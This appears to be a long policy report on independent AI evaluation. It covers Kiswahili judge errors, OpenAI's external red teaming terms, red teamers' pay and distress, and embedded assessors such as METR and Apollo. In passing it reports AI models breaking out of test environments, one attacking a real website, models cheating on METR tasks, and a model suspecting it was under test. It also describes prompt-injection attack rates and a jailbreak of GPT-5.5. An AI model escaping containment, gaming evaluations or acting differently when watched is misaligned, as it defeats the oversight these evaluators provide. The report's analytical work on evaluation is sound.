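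The judges were usually too lenient. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks in Kiswahili and human labellers pass 35 of them. If the judge wrongly passes 30 failures and wrongly fails 10 passes, it would report 55 passes, making the agent look much safer than it was.

In July the human labels took precedence, so the judges' errors did not distort the published pass rates. Those errors would be dangerous if a developer or another institute reused the judges without Swahili speakers to check them. Kenyan staff could see when a judge had misunderstood an answer, but they had no documented authority to replace the judge, rewrite its instructions or rerun the test. The Kenyan team recommended hiring more Swahili-speaking labellers and training judges specifically for Swahili.

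Control of the infrastructure does not fully explain the errors. One of the two judges supports only English, according to its developer, so trouble in other languages was predictable. The other judge, which its developer describes as multilingual, still disagreed with human labellers on 45.2 per cent of Kiswahili leak tasks. Serious errors also occurred in English. In one set of 25 English tasks with hidden instructions, Japan's labellers passed 84 per cent of an agent's attempts, while a judge passed 28 per cent.

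The February results fit the argument even less well. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, although Japan co-led the test and ran models. Telugu followed at 15 per cent, but Kiswahili was below 5. Disagreement rose in July partly because agents are harder to judge than chat answers. Labellers could also see the judge's verdict in February, which may have influenced them, but Singapore kept it off their main worksheet in July.

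### How far the evidence supports the argument

Adan and colleagues admit that the link between infrastructure and independence follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They maintain that the cases still add something, since design authority alone never raised a project above "partial" independence. But they define partial independence as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project that borrowed its infrastructure could not have scored higher.

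They also judged infrastructure authority in the joint tests mainly by whether an institute ran models, but in the African projects by who controlled the resources and whether a provider could take them away. Uhura, an African benchmark that tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, therefore counts as lacking infrastructure authority. Singapore counts as having it, although one of the agents it tested in July was a closed model that it presumably also reached through a company's service. By the stricter measure applied to the African projects, even the leading institutes depend on developers.

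The records also do not show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Japan ran models in February but apparently not in July, which does not mean it had lost the ability. France supplied a cybersecurity benchmark for Britain to run in February, then ran its own tests in the next exercise. Kenya supplied fraud tasks in much the same way in July, and it might also go on to run its own tests. Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by October 2026 that could settle the question, and they plan to interview participants.

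Official accounts differ on who led the July exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore. The exercise report names only Britain and Singapore. If the accounts differ on a leading role, smaller contributions could easily go unrecorded.

Kenya may have been freer than its classification suggests in one respect, because its institute could repeat much of the February test without anyone's permission if it had the computers and staff. That test used open-weight models and open-source software, and Singapore published the datasets. The July test would be harder to repeat because the models were anonymous and one was closed.

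The evidence is strongest on how the work was divided. Kenya contributed expertise that the leading institutes needed, but it has no documented way to continue the test without them. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and get direct access to models under written multi-year terms. They also propose that participants be able to publish separately and keep the datasets and tools they helped build. None of the evaluations with African evaluators documented all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party testing, although few academic evaluations anywhere would.

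### Who would pay for independent tests

Even if Kenya could run every test itself, the joint exercises would cover only part of what people there need to know. They test general models in artificial situations and don't examine systems already affecting people, such as a hospital's software or a welfare agency's algorithm.

For their July 2026 paper, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for independent audits and assessments of such systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in the past decade, although Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. They argue that the AI safety institutes won't fill this gap because their mandates concern frontier models and possible future dangers. This is a little unfair, since the joint tests covered ordinary fraud and privacy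 violations, but the institutes still tested models rather than the services built on them.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill. Auditors develop expertise when someone pays them to use it, and no major funder of AI in these regions requires an independent audit as a condition of funding. They want development banks and charitable funders to require one. They publish through the Eticas Foundation, part of an auditing organisation that could gain work from such a rule. The proposal is still practical, because a funder can insist on an audit in countries where no regulator does.

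Evaluators would need access and a right to publish as well as money. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare algorithm in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to the system. Eticas got access to a child-welfare system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children, and found that it largely detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it has never been released. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country, so families still can't tell whether the system scored their children.

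## OpenAI's outside red teamers

OpenAI brings in outside specialists for short periods to test its models before release, and it controls both their access and the publication of their findings. In 2024 more than 100 of them tested GPT-4o, a model that handled speech as well as text. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the model.

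The red teamers worked in four phases between March and June. Ten people first tested an early version that could handle only one exchange at a time. Thirty tested a version with image input and the first safeguards, 65 tested later versions, and 65 tested candidates for the final model through the iPhone app. These add up to 170, so if the total was close to 100, many people took part in more than one phase.

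The testers explored what GPT-4o could do, looked for risks nobody had anticipated and tried to get past its safeguards. They found, for example, that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices and added a filter that ends the conversation if the model uses any other voice.

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), an OpenAI paper by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, the company's staff usually choose the first areas to test, and the outside testers then narrow or widen them. A tester typically records the conversation, the kind of problem and how serious it seems. OpenAI then decides whether the answer broke its rules and, if no rule applies, whether to write one. The testers influence the design of the test, but OpenAI decides what counts as harm. Ahmad and colleagues say that red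 teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits set by someone other than the developer.

The system card's section on red teaming lists the testers' fields, from chemistry to child safety, but not their pay, their hours or how OpenAI selected them. It also doesn't give the number of testers for each of the 29 countries. As many as 72 of the 100 testers could be from one country, with one from each of the other 28, and having a "background" in a country is not the same as living there. A year earlier, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledged a narrower pool of experts, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and said this probably influenced how they probed politics and values.

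### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) gives a broader account of the company's outside testing and describes three forms of it.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to study a question about a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, several organisations tested how long it could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. OpenAI gave some organisations versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's written reasoning.

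In a methodology review, OpenAI runs the experiment and outside reviewers assess its methods and results. OpenAI used one when it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make its open-weight gpt-oss models through further training. Few outside groups could afford that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This is a sensible division of labour for an expensive experiment, but the reviewers had to rely on the data OpenAI gave them.

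In the third form, subject experts probe the models. OpenAI asked a panel to try biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request. The panel scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. The experts contribute professional judgement rather than a separate study with its own conclusions.

OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate activity, in which people test particular safeguards in detail and produce data for later evaluations. Its published terms are for assessors, so individual red teamers may sign different ones.

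### Pay, secrecy and approval

OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors with money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It did not publish its rates. The compensation never depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to embarrass the company.

Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements. In one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. An assessor bound by that clause cannot reveal its fee or deadline without permission, which helps explain why the public knows so little about pay.

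The same contract lets assessors use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpt doesn't limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for a decision. The approval requirement gives OpenAI more power than a right to redact would, because it can block a whole report. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, three organisations that test frontier models. Outsiders can't tell how many reports it has refused, or how many evaluators softened a draft before submitting it.

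Another excerpt is less restrictive about released models, allowing a researcher to publish non-commercial findings about them without approval. Findings about an unreleased version need permission. Suppose a researcher discovers in April that an early version gives dangerous advice, and OpenAI fixes the problem before releasing the model in June. The researcher can report without approval that the June version refuses, but needs permission to report what the April version did. Most of the confidentiality duties in that excerpt, except those covering trade secrets, lapse after two years, by which time the model will probably be obsolete.

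### A developer's guide for its own evaluators

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises outsiders on how to design and report their tests. It says evaluators should first state whether they are testing what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how several models compare. They should then describe the "harness" (the tools, memory and control software around the model) and how much computing effort they allowed. Finally, they should check for problems that could distort the score, such as a model cheating or recognising that it is in a test.

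Much of this is good advice, because a reader who sees only the final score could badly misjudge a model. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but cut the estimate to about six hours after its reviewers excluded successes the model achieved by cheating. In one of the British institute's hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59 per cent when the testers let models process ten times as much text.

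OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding product. It argues that a stripped-down harness would understate what a model can do. A better harness usually makes a model appear more dangerous as well as more useful, so the request is less self-serving than it may look. But OpenAI hopes that the guide will inform national and international standards. If it does, OpenAI would help to define a good evaluation while also granting the access and approving the reports.

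The guide doesn't cover payment or approval before publication, so an evaluator could follow every recommendation without telling readers that OpenAI had paid for the work and approved the text. A standard for outside testing could easily require evaluators to disclose both facts and the date they submitted their draft.

It also does not cover how to keep a model inside its test environment, which mattered within months. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside organisations. At the UK AI Security Institute, two of 19 such events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models. At Irregular, the firm whose faulty set-up also let Anthropic's Claude reach the internet, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

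The British institute detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests, when it permits internet access or weaker safeguards, and how quickly partners must report incidents. Short contracts need these terms as much as long ones, since a tester can do damage on its first day.

### From counting people to counting attacks

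OpenAI's recent system cards describe some of this work very differently from the GPT-4o card. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports jailbreak tests drawn from exercises by OpenAI's internal red team, and mental health tests in which simulated users held long conversations with the model. Outside experts contributed indirectly. For example, one test uses 350 virology questions that specialists with doctorates wrote and reviewed for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI can reuse these questions on each new model without recruiting the specialists again.

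For the next major model, OpenAI brought in Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems against attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for its predecessor.

These figures are much better than a headcount for comparing two models, but readers learn less from them about whose knowledge went into the test. Neither the card's robustness section nor the jailbreak section of the August report gives the number of testers, countries or languages. Languages matter because the government institutes' joint tests found safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. OpenAI could publish both kinds of figure with little effort.

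### Firms, platforms and prizes

A developer can pay for red teaming in several ways, which differ in who bears the cost of a week when nobody finds a fault.

Employees of a specialist firm normally get paid whatever they find, but the firm needs the client to come back. Two of the 17 people whom Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* were outsourced red teamers. Both described pressure to stop winning, which came from the people who had the most to lose from a bad result. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. In the other case, leaders ordered the testers to stop after they exposed a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix in a weather-forecasting system. Two interviews are too few to show how common this is, and neither concerned OpenAI.

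Crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, have also done red teaming. Anthropic used them for the experiments in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Like labellers on crowdwork platforms, they usually lack employee benefits.

In a public competition, the sponsor pays for faults rather than time. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from two rounds of what it calls an arena, though OpenAI's account of the test doesn't mention who wrote them or how much those people were paid. In a hypothetical contest with a $40,000 prize fund and 200 entrants who each spend 20 hours on it, the average pay is $10 an hour, but most entrants may get nothing. Competitions attract people a developer would never have thought to recruit. They are a poor way to find dull but serious faults, unless the organiser sets the prizes to encourage people to look for them.

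### What automation leaves for people

OpenAI now uses models to attack other models. One of them, GPT-Red, generates attacks for both training and testing. In each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce the training data. This makes it harder for Astra to pass just because it was trained on similar attacks.

Automation reduces the need for people who write thousands of similar prompts. Ahmad and colleagues expected it to spare testers some disturbing material. They also expected the remaining work to become harder, because judging an advanced chemistry answer takes more knowledge than recognising an insult. These changes probably mean fewer generalists and more demand for scarce specialists, who are better able to negotiate pay and terms.

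People still supply much of the starting material for automated testing. To test the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts written by human red teamers and used GPT-4 to generate many similar ones. A red teamer may have been paid for an hour's work on a prompt that the company can reuse for years.

Outside attacks also remain useful. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks that used hidden instructions. If attempts were independent, that rate would give attackers about a 3 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 tries, well below the 8.5 per cent in Gray Swan's test. The attacks were different, so the gap doesn't measure what GPT-Red missed, but it is a good reason not to rely on GPT-Red alone. Experts at the British institute, using Codex as an assistant, also found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request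 OpenAI had given them.

Smaller companies may automate more slowly. Eleven of 15 red teamers told Ren and colleagues that they had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they considered inaccurate or unsuited to their work. Those interviews predate OpenAI's latest automated attackers.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Content moderators read or watch harmful material that already exists, but red teamers have to help create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this "interactional labor" and argues that it carries its own risks, such as guilt at having played an abuser. It cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew nobody was being hurt. The paper argues from comparable jobs and includes no new survey of red teamers.

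The direct evidence comes from small samples. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed content in 2023, only nine of whom did any red teaming. Those nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with such material, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40 hours. Some respondents and interviewees described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness long after exposure. Red teamers could also feel worse when they succeeded, because they had produced something harmful. However, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and typical sleep quality was between fair and good.

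In a more controlled study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) had 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express the prejudice they often face because of their university. Their distress rose sharply, and five had reactions that worried the researchers, including shame and a pounding heart. Yet 14 wanted more time, and self-esteem did not change significantly. The participants were not professional red teamers, and the study had no comparison group and no measurement weeks later. It suggests that even a short session can distress testers, especially when they must draw out insults against people like themselves. Developers want testers' knowledge of such insults when they recruit for diversity.

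Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. The researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched the others for distress, and let anyone stop without losing pay. One person ended the task ten minutes early.

Commercial red teamers can't count on such care. Most companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support, and one outsourced tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. At one interviewee's company, managers gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography after men complained or left. All 67 respondents to the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers among them had used it. Almost all respondents worked full time, and the researchers recruited partly through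 employers, so the survey probably missed the people with the least support.

The basic protections are well known. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists warnings, breaks, mood checks and the right to refuse a topic, and Anthropic offered its crowdworkers several of these in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues call mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent "crucial". OpenAI's November 2025 terms cover pay but not psychological support.

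Contracts are also short, so symptoms may appear after the work has ended. Pendse and colleagues point out that many red teamers are not employees and may have no health benefits. Confidentiality rules can also stop them from discussing what they saw. A contract could address both problems by paying for counselling for some months after the last session and stating that talking to a therapist doesn't breach the non-disclosure agreement.

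## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Red teamers on short contracts test a model without seeing much of how the developer trained it or what its staff use it for. Embedded assessors are third-party evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with access to internal systems, so they see some of both. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff. A month later OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

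*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains why evaluators should work inside developers. Evaluators have mostly tested models from outside, before release, but many risks depend on how developers run and supervise models internally. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began inside OpenAI.

METR measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers or users. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies model behaviour and builds tools to do so. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, joined METR for a trial at OpenAI in the summer.

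### Trials in the spring and summer

The first arrangements of 2026 were short, and the public learned little from them. In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR told the public that it found nothing that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Few people even at METR could check that statement against the evidence, because Anthropic received the full 26-page report and only some METR staff received a redacted version.

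Around the same time, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report to each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI got a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose what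 it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site at first, and six in the end. If all three worked eight hours on each of the six days, they had about 12 minutes for each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged that these have far worse judgement than human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.)

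In September, while details of the attack were still alarming people, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow model development. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* dates his call to 12 September and says that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. On the same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

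### The terms side by side

Four of the 2026 arrangements have public terms detailed enough to compare.

| Term | METR at Anthropic (October) | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July) | Apollo at OpenAI (November) | Transluce at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; no end date reported | Two people, three weeks | Six people, four months | Number not announced; six weeks from early December |
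| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Whether models covertly subvert their alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Internal access | Broadly what Anthropic's risk teams have | Internal code and documents | Agreed code, data, training records and intermediate models | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
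| Interviews | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | Some technical staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and to say whether they were justified | No | May explain how they affect the conclusions | May say if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
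| Payment | Anthropic requires financial independence | Not reported | Not reported | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

Anthropic gave up the most control. It cannot veto METR's publications, but it can redact some information, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says includes customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may not share these categories of information with the METR team. Clubic says Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

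Only METR has all of these rights at Anthropic, as the sole evaluator on the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators on the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. The lowest tier includes groups such as SecureBio, which does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can therefore still stop some of its evaluators from publishing, much as OpenAI can under its general testing terms.

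OpenAI's agreements each start from a particular question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four:

- whether training encourages a model to subvert its alignment or controls;
- whether tests can provoke it to do so;
- whether it does so when OpenAI's own staff use it;
- whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.

To answer them, Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, study records of training runs and question partly trained versions of a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though not merely because it is unfavourable. That last promise is useful, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce, because a training record can be both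 commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and OpenAI would need to cite only the commercial reason.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. This is a serious restriction, because outsiders can't test the internal models themselves. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

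METR's new agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers or actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. METR can sample the run's transcripts, monitoring records and intermediate models, and within those limits it chooses what to look for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that METR had proposed a wider survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

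Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its staff will watch training runs, help to debug them and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although ITPro says Goodfire will also publish its findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a training run is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

### What Apollo may publish from interviews

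Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation" or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an engineer tells Apollo that the team stopped reviewing one category of suspicious transcripts in September because it was behind schedule. Apollo could check the review logs for a gap and, if it found one, publish that fact, subject to redaction. If the logs fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI might confirm it or correct a misunderstanding. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation about transcript reviews and not received one, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

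The rule exists because engineers misremember things, and one person's impression of another team's work is poor evidence for a public report. But some important facts leave few records. An evaluator can often confirm from a log that a team skipped a check, but is much less likely to find a document showing that a manager discouraged people from raising the issue. That manager may also be involved in deciding whether the company confirms the claim.

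OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo speaks with, though Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must route any follow-up about confidential matters through the company. An employee who wanted to report a problem would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to tell METR what they would tell a colleague who works on the same risks.

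### How the terms measure up to AEF-1

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (Stosz et al., 2025), sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its methods. Transluce has promised to use the standard to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

METR's position at Anthropic looks the most independent, because Anthropic can't block publication and requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report. But OpenAI chooses who does the work and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during it. Security screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a veto that required a written reason would serve that purpose and be harder to misuse than the power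 to choose them.

Whether access is adequate depends on the claim being assessed. Transluce is examining the quality of certain tests, a fairly modest task, and can probably say something useful about the ones it sees in six weeks. Apollo has to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is much more demanding. If it read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. The estimate would also not cover models or months outside the agreement. Apollo can reduce this uncertainty by searching where attempts are most likely, but only if OpenAI's records make such a search possible.

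The July trial's greatest weakness was its lack of openness, since METR and Redwood couldn't disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future, and OpenAI's November terms are more open. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. If OpenAI were to refuse five out of six requests, for example, readers would treat the findings differently, even without knowing what was in the documents.

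Beyond a minimum, GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate a concern. Apollo's four-month and Transluce's six-week assessments are not continuous, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer one for early 2027 that would also cover how test results inform release decisions. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that doesn't work. The committee is independent of the executives but belongs to the foundation's board, so this route stays inside the organisation.

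OpenAI has also tried to shape the norms for this work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Security researchers have long accepted such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The argument is much weaker for a finding that a company misjudged a risk or broke its own policy, since no attacker can exploit that.

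### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Developers have given it computing credits and free access to models, but it hardly needs their fees. A hypothetical fee of $200,000 would be less than 0.3 per cent of those commitments.

Others earn part of their income from contracts. Apollo does research and also sells a monitoring product called Watcher, so it may one day want to sell to a company it has assessed. Goodfire brings its own interpretability platform to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for a company to criticise a client that might buy it.

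A financial conflict of interest is easier to remove than an evaluator's dependence on access. An evaluator that takes no payment still needs the developer to let it in again next year, and the developer can choose someone else without giving a reason. METR's donors presumably support it partly because it sees models and records that other researchers can't. If Anthropic stopped admitting METR, losing that access would matter far more to METR than losing any fee. An evaluator could be aware of this when deciding how to word a criticism, even if nobody at the developer had threatened it.

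Dependence on the developer can also affect which questions an evaluator asks. A team with six weeks and no right to publish results on internal models has good reason to spend most of its time on released ones. Each such decision is sensible, but together they steer public findings towards subjects the developer doesn't mind discussing. Sharing an office may also bias evaluators, because people find it harder to write harshly about colleagues they spend time with.

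Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners after a bad report, and the regulator pays their salaries and can punish the bank. METR's staff have desks and access to documents, but none of that authority. The European Commission is closer to a bank regulator because of its new enforcement powers.

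Developers have reasons not to drop an evaluator that criticises them. Few organisations can do this work, and all signatories of the White House accord have promised to use outside auditors. A company that removed METR after an unfavourable review would have to explain the decision to reporters and perhaps to Congress, which protects well-known evaluators better than new ones.

### Whether an evaluator can contradict a developer

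METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and METR has reviewed them since 2025, with access to non-public evidence from the start. For the review of the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

On 20 October 2026 METR published its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would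 detect a higher risk if it existed.

A developer could quote the first half of that verdict and leave out the rest. But if a model is safe only because it isn't very capable, the reassurance may not hold for the next release, since capabilities are rising. METR's review includes this caveat, but Anthropic's own conclusion does not.

Examples left out of the public version of the review led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because those examples are confidential, readers have to take METR's word for how strong that evidence is.

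In a second review, on 5 November, METR contradicted Anthropic more directly, concluding that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate assessment published that day, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

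So the redaction categories can be narrow and still cover most of the best evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would interest every competitor. But the public knows the size of the redaction only because METR had the right to describe it. Under the terms of the July trial at OpenAI, METR could have published the same estimate without being able to disclose that most of the supporting evidence was missing.

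On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A public disagreement over the pace of research five days earlier would have been hard to ignore, though the timing doesn't prove that METR changed anyone's mind at Anthropic.

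Early in 2026, Apollo tested preliminary versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it suspected a test. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it doesn't. Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop.

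Publishing the clean results with a caveat would have been easy, and many readers would have taken them as a pass. Anthropic, to its credit, published the refusal. It also released the model, which shows that a refusal has little power when no rule makes a release depend on an outside assessment. Apollo continued to assess models for developers, and its *Scheming research* lists a July assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

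These cases are encouraging about METR and Apollo but are a poor guide to evaluators in general, because METR doesn't need Anthropic's money and Apollo has an established reputation. A smaller firm may have neither advantage.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees willing to help them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press quoted its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

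The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

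The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak's duties could have included talking to METR, and a particular message could still have broken a rule about what he could send or which channel he could use. The company could also have enforced a vague rule selectively against people whose help to outsiders had become inconvenient. Deciding between these explanations would require seeing the messages and the policy in force at the time.

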